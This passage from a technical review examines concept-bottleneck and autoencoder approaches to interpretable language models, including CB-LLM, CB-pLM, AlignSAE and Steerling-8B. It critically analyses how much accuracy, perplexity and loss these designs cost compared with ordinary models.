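The pictures were still not fully readable, despite the loss in performance. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the average similarity to the target was 0.614 in the top tenth of positions and 0.224 overall. Requiring readability also reduces capacity, because it leaves fewer pictures for the encoder to use. If every picture had to match one of the 1,613 symbols exactly, it could convey at most 10.7 bits, compared with 5,120 bits for an unrestricted picture.

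### What the pictures carry

To test whether the model uses only what a person would see, Furuichi and Tan added noise to the pictures that best matched their targets. Giving random colours to 1% of the pixels, about ten in each picture, lowered the similarity from 0.898 to 0.880 but raised the KL divergence from 0.653 to 1.385. With 5% of the pixels changed, the similarity was still 0.813, while perplexity at these positions rose from 41 to 727. This suggests that information leaks through details that hardly affect the picture's appearance. But the decoder may also perform badly on random pixels because it was never trained on such pictures, and the test does not separate the two explanations.

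The recognisable content does have some effect on the model's predictions. After "My favorite animal is the", the model's most likely next word was "elephant". When Furuichi and Tan replaced the picture at "the" with a clean drawing of milk, the most likely next word became "milk". In 72 such replacements, the new concept's word was among the ten most likely next words 37 times and ranked first 14 times.

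### How far the result generalises

Reconstruction and readability also conflict when the code is text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to rebuild the state from the description. In some early runs, the descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented this by first training both models on ordinary summaries and by adding a KL penalty. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the method on three open models and found that false claims in the descriptions became more common as reconstruction improved. These results support the idea that requiring a readable code makes reconstruction worse, but they concern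 explanations of hidden states and do not measure the effect of readability on perplexity.

The 70% figure comes from one language model, one symbol set, one layer and one random seed. The model may also be unusual. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM2* describes a predecessor that uses convolutions, which combine nearby tokens, in 10 of its 16 blocks and attention in the other six.

Limited capacity may reduce performance more in a sparse concept layer such as an SAE than in the Pixel Auto-Encoder. A picture can hold 5,120 bits, whereas the choice of 32 active units out of 131,072 conveys about 426, plus whatever their strengths add. Making the units readable may reduce performance less, because a label constrains only the unit it names, while a target picture constrains all 1,024 pixels at once.

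In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) built such a layer for GPT-2. They first trained an SAE on reconstruction and sparsity, then used labels to tie six units to relations such as birth date and university, leaving 10,000 units unlabelled. They also penalised correlation between the two groups. To test the labelled units, they added a unit's decoder direction to the hidden state, for instance to make the model answer a question about a birth date with the person's university. This worked in 85% of cases at the best layer, but in only 5% without the correlation penalty. Like steering with an ordinary SAE, these edits keep the error term, so they do not measure how much performance the model loses when it runs on the layer's output.

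## CB-LLM and CB-pLM: named concepts beside a free channel

AlignSAE has six labelled units and 10,000 unlabelled ones, but the model still receives whatever both groups leave out. CB-LLM and CB-pLM drop this error term and compute each prediction only from named concepts and a free channel. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2024) builds CB-LLM by converting pretrained models such as Llama3-8B. *Concept Bottleneck Language Models for Protein Design* (Ismail, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) trains CB-pLM, a protein sequence model, with its concepts in place from the start.

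CB-LLM has one version that classifies text and another that generates it. The classifier has no free channel, since its only output is a label such as "positive" or "sport", and a long enough list of concepts may be sufficient to predict that label.

### Labelling texts without annotators

Koh's image classifiers needed a label for every concept in every training picture. Labelling text by hand is slower, because an annotator may have to read a whole document to judge one concept. In *Interpreting Pretrained Language Models via Concept Bottlenecks (Extended Abstract)*, Tan, Cheng and colleagues used ChatGPT for part of this work, in a system called C3M. People choose a few concepts, such as food, ambiance and service for restaurant reviews, then ChatGPT suggests more and labels the texts for all of them. Because some of ChatGPT's labels are wrong, they train the model on blends of two texts,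 one with human labels and one drawn from the whole collection. Each blend averages the two texts' hidden states, concept labels and task labels.

On restaurant reviews, a plain bottleneck lowered BERT's accuracy from 80.5% to 77.4%. With blending, accuracy rose to 94.4%. This gain over ordinary BERT is hard to interpret because that model never trained on concept labels, and Tan and colleagues present the figures as a "conceptual" summary of their earlier results. The three-point drop is a better indication of how much the bottleneck itself reduces accuracy.

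Asking a language model about every text and concept separately is impractical for large datasets. DBpedia has 560,000 training texts and CB-LLM uses 476 concepts for it, so asking about each pair would take about 267 million requests. Sun and colleagues need only one request per class. They show ChatGPT four typical features of a class, such as negative film reviews, and ask for more. They request 100 more for each class of film review, 50 for each news topic and 30 for each type of encyclopedia entry.

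To score the texts, they use a small model that turns sentences into vectors. If $\mathcal{E}$ is this model, the score of concept $c_i$ for text $x$ is

$$s_i(x) = \mathcal{E}(c_i)\cdot\mathcal{E}(x).$$

Scoring the largest dataset took about 1.6 hours. Llama3-8B-Instruct needed 8.8 hours to label just 1,000 DBpedia texts.

These scores are only rough measures of whether a concept is present, so Sun and colleagues correct them using the class labels. ChatGPT produced the concepts class by class, so each concept belongs to a known class. The corrected score is

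$$\tilde{s}_i(x) = \begin{cases} s_i(x) & \text{if } s_i(x) > 0 \text{ and } c_i \text{ belongs to the class of } x,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a review praises the lobster but complains about the price, and its scores are 0.6 for "Amazing flavors" and 0.5 for "Overpriced". The corrected scores are 0 and 0.5 if the reviewer gave a low rating, or 0.6 and 0 if the rating was high.

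The next step trains the language model and the concept layer together so that the units match the corrected scores. The loss uses a cosine similarity with the values cubed first, which gives the largest scores the most influence. Finally, a linear classifier learns to predict the class from the concept activations $z$, with negative activations set to zero:

$$\min_{W,b}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(Wz + b,\, y) + \lambda\left(\alpha\|W\|_1 + \tfrac{1-\alpha}{2}\|W\|_2^2\right).$$

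The penalty, with $\lambda = 0.0007$ and $\alpha = 0.99$, pushes most weights to zero, so each class depends on a few concepts. The classifier is trained after the concept layer, as in Koh's sequential scheme.

### What the classifier loses

The table gives test accuracy in per cent for RoBERTa-base, a pretrained text encoder. The baseline is the same encoder fine-tuned without concepts. SST2 consists of short extracts from film reviews.

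| Data | Classes | Concepts | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | CB-LLM, uncorrected | CB-LLM, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 208 | 94.62 | 90.12 | 94.07 |
| Yelp | 2 | 248 | 97.78 | 93.12 | 98.06 |
| AG News | 4 | 216 | 95.08 | 90.09 | 94.53 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 476 | 99.17 | 98.31 | 99.28 |

Without correction, the bottleneck loses 0.9 to 5.0 points. With correction, it does slightly better than the baseline on two datasets and about half a point worse on the other two. On AG News, half a point means about 11% more errors. With GPT-2 as the pretrained model, AG News accuracy falls further, from 94.46% to 92.61%, which is a third more errors. With Gemma2-2B, the corrected CB-LLM beats the fine-tuned model on Yelp by 2.3 points, but that baseline was probably weak, since the fine-tuned Gemma scores only 96.29%, below both the smaller RoBERTa and GPT-2.

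The correction closes most of the gap, but it also changes what the units learn. A concept's corrected score is positive only if the concept belongs to the text's correct class, so any positive score identifies that class. A layer that reproduced the scores perfectly would therefore classify almost every text correctly, even if the concepts were arbitrary phrases assigned to each class. High accuracy after correction is weak evidence that the concepts themselves are sufficient.

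The sparsity results fit this interpretation. In the GPT-2 version without correction, making the final layer sparse lowered accuracy on every dataset, by up to 0.8 points on DBpedia. After correction, sparsity made almost no difference, as we would expect if many units already indicate the class and a few of them are enough to predict it.

However, the units did not simply copy the class label. Sun and colleagues show a negative review, much like the lobster example, that activated "Amazing flavors" even though its corrected score must have been zero. They also paid raters to judge whether the texts that activated a unit most strongly fitted its concept. The average rating was 4.12 out of 5, compared with 2.75 for a classifier trained on labels from Llama3-8B-Instruct, but on SST2 both scored 3.47. The SST2 texts that most activated "Clever and unexpected humor" included a complaint about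 a film that relied on crude slapstick.

Although the classifier with Llama's labels had labels for only 1,000 texts per dataset, it was more accurate than the uncorrected CB-LLM on SST2, Yelp and DBpedia when both used RoBERTa. With GPT-2, it was less accurate on all four datasets. The sentence-vector scores take much less compute to produce than a language model's labels, but they don't consistently give better accuracy. CB-LLM's advantage with RoBERTa comes mainly from the correction.

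Editing a concept can also lower accuracy. When Sun and colleagues removed "Overpriced" from the Yelp classifier, its predictions for 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate model judged that 79% of these reviews did complain about the price, so the edit mostly affected the reviews it was meant to affect. But the classifier had been right on about 98% of reviews before the edit, so most of the changed predictions probably contradicted the reviewers' own ratings. A developer may accept this loss of accuracy if price should not affect the prediction.

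### Whether the concept set is complete

In CB-LLM, ChatGPT supplies about as many concepts as it is asked for, and no step checks whether they cover what the task requires. Too few concepts may lower accuracy, while too many make the explanations harder to read. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Unsupervised Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho et al., 2025) proposes a way to decide when to stop adding concepts.

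Their system, CT-CBM, starts from a classifier that somebody has already fine-tuned. A language model with 9 billion parameters lists the topics of each text, and a clustering step merges similar topics into candidate concepts. The system adds the candidates in order of importance. As it does so, it trains a temporary connection from the text's hidden state directly to the class scores, bypassing the concepts. This *residual connection* can learn whatever the current concepts miss. For class $k$, its share of the score is

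$$I_k = \frac{|r_k|}{|r_k| + \sum_i |a_{ki}\,z_i|},$$

where $r_k$ is the residual connection's contribution, $z_i$ is the activation of concept $i$ and $a_{ki}$ is its weight. When the average share stops falling, CT-CBM chooses the set with the lowest share and removes the connection.

A low residual share does not prove that the concepts are sufficient, because the formula counts contributions at full size even when they cancel. If two concepts contribute $+3$ and $-3$ to a class and the residual connection contributes $1$, the residual share is only one seventh, but the residual connection determines the entire score.

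The experiments also leave this question open. CT-CBM used only 9 to 16 concepts, compared with 41 to 100 in the versions of C3M and CB-LLM that Bhan and colleagues tested. On AG News and DBpedia, all the bottlenecks built on BERT came within about one point of the unrestricted model. On Medical Abstracts, they scored from 57.5% to 61.4%, while unrestricted BERT reached only 62.7%. CT-CBM lost 2.5 to 5.2 points on this task across BERT and a larger encoder, DeBERTa. Its stopping rule therefore did not guarantee a complete set of concepts on the hardest of the four tasks, although Bhan and colleagues describe the system as reaching the original model's performance throughout.

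### The text generator

Even a complete list of topics would not be enough to generate text. Suppose the layer before the output head had four units, one for each AG News topic, so that the logits depended only on those four activations. If the sport unit had the same activation after "The striker scored a" and "The match ended because of", and the other three units were at zero, the model would predict the same next-word probabilities after both.

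Sun and colleagues therefore add an unlabelled layer beside the concept units. Llama3-8B's final hidden state $h$ goes to both, and a linear layer combines their outputs into logits:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(f_c(h)), \qquad u = f_u(h), \qquad \ell = W_c\,z + W_u\,u.$$

The vector $z$ contains the named concepts and $u$ is the free channel. The concepts are the datasets' classes: two each for SST2 and Yelp, four for AG News and 14 for DBpedia. The automatic scoring method could supply other concepts, but the experiments used the classes because they make it easy to check whether the right unit is active.

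If nothing restrains the free channel, it can supply the topic as well as the grammar and the names. The "sport" unit might then detect sport without affecting the words that follow. CB-LLM discourages this with an *adversary*, a linear classifier $g$ that tries to identify the concept from $u$. The free channel learns to make this impossible while $g$ keeps trying. Training minimises the sum of the five quantities in this table, with the last one multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

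| Term | Definition | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{L}_c$ | Cross-entropy between the concept units and the text's label | Ties each unit to its concept |
| $\mathcal{L}_t$ | Cross-entropy on the next token | Trains the model to predict text |
| $\mathcal{L}_e$ | $\sum_j p_j \log p_j$, with $p = \mathrm{softmax}(g(u))$ | Trains the free channel to leave $g$ uncertain |
| $\mathcal{L}_d$ | Cross-entropy between $g(u)$ and the text's label | Trains $g$ to find any remaining trace of the concept |
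| $R(W_c)$ | The sparsity penalty from the classifier, on the concept-to-token weights | Limits how many words each concept affects |

With four topics, $\mathcal{L}_e$ is lowest, at $-\ln 4 \approx -1.39$, when $g$ gives each topic a probability of one quarter. It rises towards zero as $g$ puts more of the probability on one topic. The adversarial terms and $g$ are used only during training. All the other parts are trained at the same time, as in Koh's joint scheme.

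Two of these terms may conflict with predicting the next token. The sparsity penalty applies only to the concept weights, so the model can avoid it by using the free channel instead. The adversary counters this by penalising concept information in the free channel, but prediction needs some of that information. After "The quarterback threw a", the free channel should favour "pass" or "touchdown", and activations that do this will often reveal that the text is about sport. If the free channel removes every trace of the topic, the model has to replace the lost information through a single sport unit, which cannot distinguish one sporting phrase from another.

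### How well the generator writes

Sun and colleagues had each model generate text without a prompt and measured the text's quality as perplexity under the original Llama3-8B. The perplexities below show how predictable the generated text is to Llama3-8B, not how well CB-LLM predicts text written by people. The baseline is Llama3-8B fine-tuned on the same data without a bottleneck.

| Data | Named concepts | Fine-tuned Llama3-8B | CB-LLM, no adversary | CB-LLM | CB-LLM relative to baseline |
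|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 2 | 84.70 | 59.19 | 116.22 | 1.37 |
| Yelp | 2 | 6.62 | 12.39 | 13.03 | 1.97 |
| AG News | 4 | 12.52 | 17.93 | 18.25 | 1.46 |
| DBpedia | 14 | 41.50 | 35.13 | 37.59 | 0.91 |

They consider these scores similar, because text that is no longer fluent can reach a perplexity of about 500. This is reasonable if the aim is to show that the sentences remain grammatical. But perplexity on Yelp nearly doubles, an increase of 0.68 nats per token. Across Llama3-8B, Llama2-13B and Mistral-7B, the bottleneck raised perplexity in 10 of 12 comparisons, and the median ratio was about 1.47.

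These ratios cannot be compared directly with the loss gaps of SAEs or codebooks, because they are based on Llama3-8B's scores for generated text. A model that repeated one common sentence would score very well but predict real reviews very badly, and a model that wrote unusual but accurate film criticism would score poorly. The baseline is well chosen because it has had the same fine-tuning, but measuring how much the bottleneck worsens prediction would require both models' loss on the same held-out text.

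On Yelp and AG News, most of the increase in perplexity appears even without the adversary. Adding the adversary raises perplexity by only 2% to 7% on every dataset except SST2, where it almost doubles perplexity. Yet without the adversary, perplexity on SST2 was lower than the ordinary fine-tuned model's. Such large swings in both directions suggest that the SST2 scores are noisy.

The adversary makes the named units far more useful for controlling what the model writes. Without it, turning up one of the 14 DBpedia units made the model write the chosen kind of text in 21% of cases. With it, the rate was 76%, and perplexity was 7% higher. In both versions, the units identified the topic nearly as accurately as a Llama3-8B fine-tuned to classify it, with differences below one point. A developer who did not need control could therefore leave the adversary out without losing detection accuracy.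 The paper summarizes the performance loss as "within 1% gap", which fits these accuracy differences but not the change in perplexity.

### CB-pLM: named concepts from the start of training

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters, using a different letter for each of the 20 standard kinds. CB-pLM is a *masked language model*, trained on these strings to predict a hidden 25% of the letters from the letters on both sides. Ismail and colleagues trained it at four sizes, from 24 million to 3 billion parameters, on two large public collections of sequences.

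The model has 718 named concepts. Some are physical properties that software can calculate from the sequence, such as electric charge. Others come from databases and record the organism a protein belongs to, its function or its location in the cell. Beside them is a free channel of "unknown" features, and a linear layer turns both into predictions of the hidden letters. The training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}(c_i - \hat{c}_i)^2.$$

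Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}$ is the cross-entropy on the hidden letters, $c_i$ is the true value of concept $i$ and $\hat{c}_i$ is the model's prediction. Many proteins lack some database entries, so the concept loss skips missing values. To reduce leakage, Ismail and colleagues chose Koh's independent scheme, in which the final layer trains on true concept values.

The *orthogonality loss* $\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}}$ lowers the cosine similarity between the named-concept vector and the free-channel vector. The two can still carry the same information. For example, a named vector $(c, 0)$ and a free vector $(0, c)$ are always orthogonal, yet both contain the concept's value $c$. A linear classifier like the adversary in CB-LLM would detect the copy in the free vector. The orthogonality loss is therefore a weaker constraint than adversarial training, but it doesn't require a second network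 or competing objectives. Steerling-8B uses an independence loss for the same purpose.

### Why proteins are an easier setting

Many protein properties have exact formulas. Aromaticity is the share of amino acids that are F, W or Y, so a chain of 200 amino acids with 16 of these has an aromaticity of 0.08. GRAVY, a standard measure of how strongly a protein repels water, is the average of fixed values assigned to its amino acids. Software can calculate such labels for millions of sequences without error or disagreement. There is no formula for sarcasm or the quality of a legal argument, and CB-LLM lost accuracy when it used uncorrected sentence-vector scores, which shows how rough an automatic substitute can be.

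The properties are also closely related to what the model predicts. If a protein should have high aromaticity, the letters F, W and Y become more likely, and CB-pLM's vocabulary has only 33 entries, including special symbols. In text, knowing that a review is positive helps little in choosing the next word from Llama3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens.

A small vocabulary also makes the final layer easier to check. In the 24-million-parameter model, the charge concept had negative weights for the acidic amino acids D and E and positive weights for the basic amino acids R and K. A biologist can compare these weights with known chemistry. Ismail and colleagues also trained a version with badly scaled aromaticity values. Its aromaticity weights were all close to zero, and changing that concept had no effect on the output. Average perplexity might not reveal this kind of failure, since the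 free channel can supply the missing information.

Not every concept has this advantage. The database annotations come from earlier laboratory work or from comparison with known proteins, and they are often missing. Only properties that depend on the sequence alone have exact labels, including the 14 that Ismail and colleagues used to test control.

### What CB-pLM costs in performance

The table gives perplexity on 10,000 antibody sequences. C-pLM and CC-pLM are *conditional* models, which receive the concept values as extra input. CC-pLM also predicts those values. Both use the same training data as CB-pLM. ESM2 and LBSTER are ordinary protein models from other projects.

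| Model | Receives true concept values at test time | 24M | 150M | 650M | 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBSTER | No | 8.20 | 2.97 | – | – |
| ESM2 | No | – | 4.84 | 3.41 | 3.01 |
| C-pLM | Yes | 4.57 | 2.62 | – | – |
| CC-pLM | Yes | 4.07 | 2.74 | – | – |
| CB-pLM | No | 4.29 | 3.20 | 2.48 | 2.50 |

CB-pLM has a lower perplexity than ESM2 at all three sizes where both exist. It does much better than LBSTER at 24 million parameters but slightly worse, by 0.07 nats, at 150 million. A bottleneck is unlikely to halve perplexity at one size and raise it at another, so much of the variation probably comes from the training data and other details of the recipe. These comparisons suggest that a model with named concepts can compete with good existing models, but they don't isolate the concept layer's effect.

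The conditional models match CB-pLM more closely in training, but they have an advantage at test time because they receive the true concept values, which are computed from the complete sequence, including the letters that the model has to predict. If a chain of 200 letters has an aromaticity of 0.08 and only 15 of the visible letters are F, W or Y, then one of the hidden letters must also be F, W or Y. CB-pLM has to estimate the concept values from the visible letters. At 150 million parameters, its loss is 0.20 nats higher than C-pLM's and 0.16 higher than CC-pLM's, and some of this difference comes from lacking the information about hidden letters. At 24 million parameters, its loss is between theirs.

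The independent scheme may add to the difference. During training, the final layer receives exact concept values and could learn to use the same hints. At test time it receives the model's estimates, which supply those hints less precisely. The same mismatch arises in Koh's bird task, where the independent version made more errors than the joint version.

A model with the same size, data and training but without concepts or extra input would measure any performance loss directly. Ismail and colleagues conclude that interpretability does not compromise performance. Their results make a large loss unlikely but are compatible with a modest one, particularly at 150 million parameters. The results also cover only antibodies, one of many families in the training data. Between 650 million and 3 billion parameters, CB-pLM's perplexity did not improve, while ESM2's fell from 3.41 to 3.01. One test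 set with no matched model at those sizes is not enough to tell whether the concept layer had begun to limit performance.

Ismail and colleagues also report performance comparable to ordinary protein models on downstream tasks. They used several models to redesign the antibody drug siltuximab so that it would repel water less, changing at most five amino acids. CB-pLM achieved the second-largest shift, behind LaMBO-2, a classifier-guided diffusion model. They had trained the competing models specifically for this task, whereas CB-pLM had learned the property as one of 718. The redesigned proteins scored about as natural as the original under a separate language model, so using the concept did not noticeably reduce the quality of the output.

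The conditional models, which take concepts as input instead, gave less control than CB-pLM. With 24 million parameters, changing a concept moved the protein's property in the intended direction 97% of the time in CB-pLM, 82% in CC-pLM and 76% in C-pLM, compared with about 50% by chance. A conditional model can learn to ignore its extra inputs. At 150 million parameters, C-pLM had the lowest perplexity, but its control rate fell to 69%, while CB-pLM's was 98%.

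### Converting a model or training from scratch

CB-LLM takes much less training than a new language model because it starts from the pretrained Llama3-8B, and converting it takes roughly as long as ordinary fine-tuning. It learns its few concepts from narrow collections of reviews, news or encyclopedia entries. Sun and colleagues test it on the same kinds of text, so their results don't show whether the converted model keeps Llama's abilities in areas such as arithmetic or translation.

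CB-pLM can learn its hidden features and concepts together throughout pretraining, so its developers don't have to fit concepts to features the model has already learned. But they need labels for the entire training collection and must pay for a complete training run. Replacing a concept later may also require retraining more of the model than it would in CB-LLM.

Neither study isolates the effect of the named concepts and free channel on loss. Sun and colleagues compare their generator with the right baseline but do not measure how well it predicts text written by people. Ismail and colleagues do measure prediction on real sequences, but they have no otherwise identical model without the bottleneck for comparison.

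Training a general text model this way also requires concept labels across a pretraining collection, and neither a chemical formula nor a handful of document classes is enough for that. For Steerling-8B, Guide Labs labelled chunks of text with concepts from its library of more than 33,000.

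## What the concept module costs Steerling as models grow

Guide Labs reports no 8-billion-parameter model trained like Steerling-8B but without the concept module, so the best evidence of how the module affects performance comes from smaller models. Madsen and colleagues trained two pairs of model families, each with one family that has the module and a similar one that doesn't. The models in one pair are autoregressive, which means they predict the next token. Those in the other use causal diffusion, Steerling's own method, which fills in masked tokens block by block. In both pairs, the module splits the hidden state into named concepts, a free channel and an error term.

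They conclude that the module causes a "small, fixed" offset in scaling instead of a growing penalty. This offset is in the fitted exponents, which describe how fast the loss falls as training compute grows. A user would care more about the loss gap at a given amount of compute, and the published figures suggest that this gap was neither fixed nor especially small over the measured range.

### The IsoFLOP sweep

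The same amount of compute can train a small model on a lot of text or a large model on less. In an *IsoFLOP sweep*, researchers fix the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs), train models of several sizes with that budget, and find the size with the lowest loss. Repeating this at several budgets, or *slices*, shows how the lowest achievable loss changes with compute. This is a fair way to compare two designs because each can use its own best model size.

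For an ordinary model, the training compute per token is

$$M = 6P + 12LdN,$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters outside the token embeddings, $L$ the number of layers, $d$ the length of the hidden state and $N$ the length of the text sequence. A budget of $10^{19}$ FLOPs trains an 85M-parameter model on about 11.2 billion tokens, or a 400M model on 2.9 billion.

The concept module adds

$$6(2dn) + 6(2dR + Rm)$$

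The first term gives the FLOPs per token for the $n = 33{,}732$ named concepts, and the second gives those for the $m = 101{,}196$ units of the free channel, whose directions the module stores in a compressed form of rank $R = 256$. With the module, the compute budget covers only 7.3 billion tokens for the 85M model. The table applies these formulas to some of the model sizes in the sweep and to Steerling.

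| Model size without the module | Module's share of all parameters | Added training compute per token |
|---|---|---|
| 10M | 89% | 191% |
| 85M | 55% | 52% |
| 400M | 26% | 19% |
| 1.5B | 12% | 10% |
| 5B | 5% | 4% |
| 8B (Steerling) | 4% | about 3% |

The concept library stays the same size as models grow, so it makes up a much larger share of the smallest models than of the largest. Madsen and colleagues therefore gave the concept families higher compute budgets. The ordinary families used budgets of $6\times10^{18}$, $10^{19}$, $3\times10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOPs, and the concept families used $10^{19}$, $3\times10^{19}$, $1.1\times10^{20}$ and $3.09\times10^{20}$.

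These budgets span a factor of about 50 in compute, much less than the "three orders of magnitude" the paper describes. Both models in a pair have results only between about $10^{19}$ and $10^{20}$ FLOPs, a factor of ten. The range exceeds three orders of magnitude only if it includes Steerling-8B, which used $7.6\times10^{22}$ FLOPs and has no ordinary counterpart.

Within each slice, Madsen and colleagues fitted a parabola to loss against the logarithm of model size and took its lowest point as the best loss, $\mathcal{L}^*$. They then fitted a power law to the four lowest points of each family:

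$$\mathcal{L}^*(C) = a\,C^{\alpha_L}.$$

All runs used the same text, optimiser, learning rate and batch size, so the module is the main difference within each pair. A run's compute could differ from its target by up to 15%, which changes the loss by only about 0.02 or 0.03 nats at these exponents.

### What the exponents mean

| Family | Loss exponent $\alpha_L$ | 90% interval | Fall in loss from ten times the compute |
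|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.062 to −0.058 | 12.9% |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | −0.072 to −0.067 | 14.9% |
| Causal diffusion | −0.053 | −0.057 to −0.049 | 11.5% |
| Causal diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | −0.075 to −0.069 | 15.3% |

In both pairs, the loss falls faster with the module as models grow. Madsen and colleagues think the concept families' exponents probably overstate how fast the loss falls at larger scales, because the oversized library raises the losses of the smallest models and makes the later improvement look faster. They do not claim that concept models would eventually overtake ordinary ones, although the exponents would imply this if taken at face value.

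The different slice targets are unlikely to explain the steeper exponents. Loss curves usually flatten as compute grows, so fitting the concept families at higher budgets should have made their exponents shallower.

These results also do not establish that the offset is fixed. Each family has one exponent, fitted to four points, so each pair gives only one offset, and we cannot check whether it stays the same at larger scales. If two exponents differ, the ratio between the two losses must change with compute. For the diffusion pair, that ratio falls by about 4% with every tenfold increase in compute. The intervals reflect how far the measured losses scatter around the parabolas, but do not cover the possibility that a power law is the wrong shape or that a different learning rate would suit one family better.

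The module also changes the optimal model size for a given amount of compute. In the autoregressive pair, when compute increases tenfold, the optimal size grows by a factor of 3.4 without the module and 4.2 with it. For diffusion, the direction of the change is unclear because the paper gives two size exponents for the concept family, 0.503 and 0.686, and the ordinary family's exponent of 0.632 lies between them.

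The diffusion loss is the average cross-entropy on hidden tokens, with the share of hidden tokens varying from almost none to almost all. Predicting a word is much harder when 90% of the text is missing than when 10% is, so the loss depends on how the average weights these cases. When Madsen and colleagues estimated the loss of the same ordinary diffusion models in four ways, the estimates differed by up to a nat, and the loss exponent ranged from −0.071 to −0.039. The researchers used a single method for both members of the pair, so that comparison is valid, but neither the exponents nor the losses can be compared with those of autoregressive models.

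### The loss gap at equal compute

The paper plots the losses for each slice without printing their values. For diffusion models with concepts, two other numbers are enough to recover the fitted line. Its exponent is −0.072, and extending it to Steerling's compute gives a loss of about 2.25 nats. At $10^{20}$ FLOPs the line therefore gives

$$2.25 \times \left(\frac{7.6\times10^{22}}{10^{20}}\right)^{0.072} \approx 3.63 \text{ nats}.$$

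The plot axis in the June version by Madsen and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the ordinary diffusion models' loss. Its lowest mark is 3.4 and the marks are 0.2 apart, so the axis begins between 3.2 and 3.4. Plotting software normally leaves a small margin below the lowest point, which here belongs to the $10^{20}$ slice. The best loss in that slice was therefore probably between 3.25 and 3.45 nats, and the loss gap was roughly 0.2 to 0.4 nats. A concept model would need about two to five times as much compute to close that gap.

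The same reasoning gives a similar result for the autoregressive pair. The ordinary models' best loss, at $10^{20}$ FLOPs, was probably between 2.45 and 2.65 nats. The concept models' best, at three times that compute, was probably between 2.65 and 2.85. Adjusting for the extra compute with the fitted exponent gives a gap of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 nats at $10^{20}$ FLOPs, which makes the concept models' perplexity roughly 22% to 82% higher.

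These are rough estimates, which the exact slice losses would confirm or correct. But they are well above the gaps of 0.05 to 0.14 nats between PRISM and its matched GPT models, so "small" understates them.

The gap also appears to shrink with more compute. In the diffusion fits, it is roughly 0.4 to 0.6 nats at $10^{19}$ FLOPs, about 0.2 more than at $10^{20}$. This is encouraging for larger models, where the module takes up a smaller share of the parameters and compute. However, the results cover only a factor of ten in compute, which is too narrow a range to show whether the gap would shrink to almost nothing or level off at a value that still matters.

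The module's extra compute explains little of the gap. In an 800M model, it adds about 14% to the compute per token, which should raise the loss by less than 0.03 nats according to the scaling exponent for ordinary diffusion models. Because the error term restores the hidden state exactly, the rest of the gap probably comes from how the extra loss terms and training schedule change the model. For example, training randomly drops the error term so that the model relies more on the concepts.

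A strict bottleneck, with no error term, would perform worse. Madsen and colleagues trained a 1.5B model with and without the term. Without it, the loss was clearly higher throughout training, and accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36%. Random guessing scores 25%, so removing the error term eliminated nearly half of the model's above-chance accuracy. They kept the term, partly because they didn't know how the damage would grow with scale. Changes to the free channel had much less effect. Widening it from three to five times the number of named concepts did not improve performance, and compressing its directions did not reduce performance.

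Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025), in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, had already compared models with and without the module, at three sizes in each family. The models in each pair had the same transformer layers and training text. Their average accuracy on five multiple-choice tests was almost the same throughout training, and their fitted loss curves were nearly parallel. The paper describes the difference as a "modest constant penalty" at equal compute. The later study also found a penalty, but with changing exponents.

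Accuracy on such tests is a poor measure of the penalty's size. Madsen and colleagues say that standard accuracy is close to random for models of around a billion parameters and can't distinguish between configurations. Two accuracy curves can therefore overlap even when the losses differ by several tenths of a nat.

### Why the lower loss floors do not favour concepts

Madsen and colleagues also fitted a formula with a lower limit:

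$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_\infty + A\,P^{-\alpha} + B\,D^{-\beta}.$$

Here $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $\mathcal{L}_\infty$ is the *loss floor*, the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and training text. In both pairs, the fitted floor is much lower with the module.

| Pair | Floor without module | 90% interval | Floor with module | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
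| Autoregressive | 1.857 | 1.52 to 1.93 | 1.193 | 0.49 to 1.59 |
| Causal diffusion | 2.658 | 1.95 to 2.84 | 1.942 | 0.14 to 2.47 |

These floors are too uncertain to show that concepts would eventually improve predictions by about 0.7 nats, as the fitted values imply. The intervals overlap in both pairs, and the interval for diffusion with concepts is more than two nats wide. There is also no good reason for the true floors to differ by this much, because both families learn from the same text, which is equally unpredictable whether or not the model has a concept layer.

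High losses at small budgets can by themselves produce a low estimated floor. Suppose an ordinary family of models has losses of 3.00, 2.80 and 2.66 at three budgets, each ten times the last. The second improvement, 0.14, is 0.7 times the first, 0.20, and continuing that pattern gives a floor of 2.33. Now suppose a concept family has losses of 3.30, 2.95 and 2.70 at the same budgets. It is worse at every budget, but its improvements are larger, and the same calculation gives a floor of 2.08.

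### The loss of the 8B model

Steerling-8B reached a loss of 2.72 nats after training on 1.35 trillion tokens. The formula with a floor, fitted only to the small diffusion models with concepts, had predicted 2.61, which was 0.11 nats too low. The simple power law had predicted 2.25, which was 0.47 nats too low.

This result is useful to a developer planning a larger concept model, since the prediction extends to about 250 times the compute of the top slice. But the prediction comes from concept models, so its accuracy doesn't show how an ordinary model would have done. If the module had raised the loss by half a nat at every size, the prediction could have been just as accurate. Extending the ordinary diffusion family's curve to the same compute would have given a more direct estimate of the module's effect on loss, but the curve's floor could be anywhere between 1.95 and 2.84, so the estimate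 would have been very uncertain.

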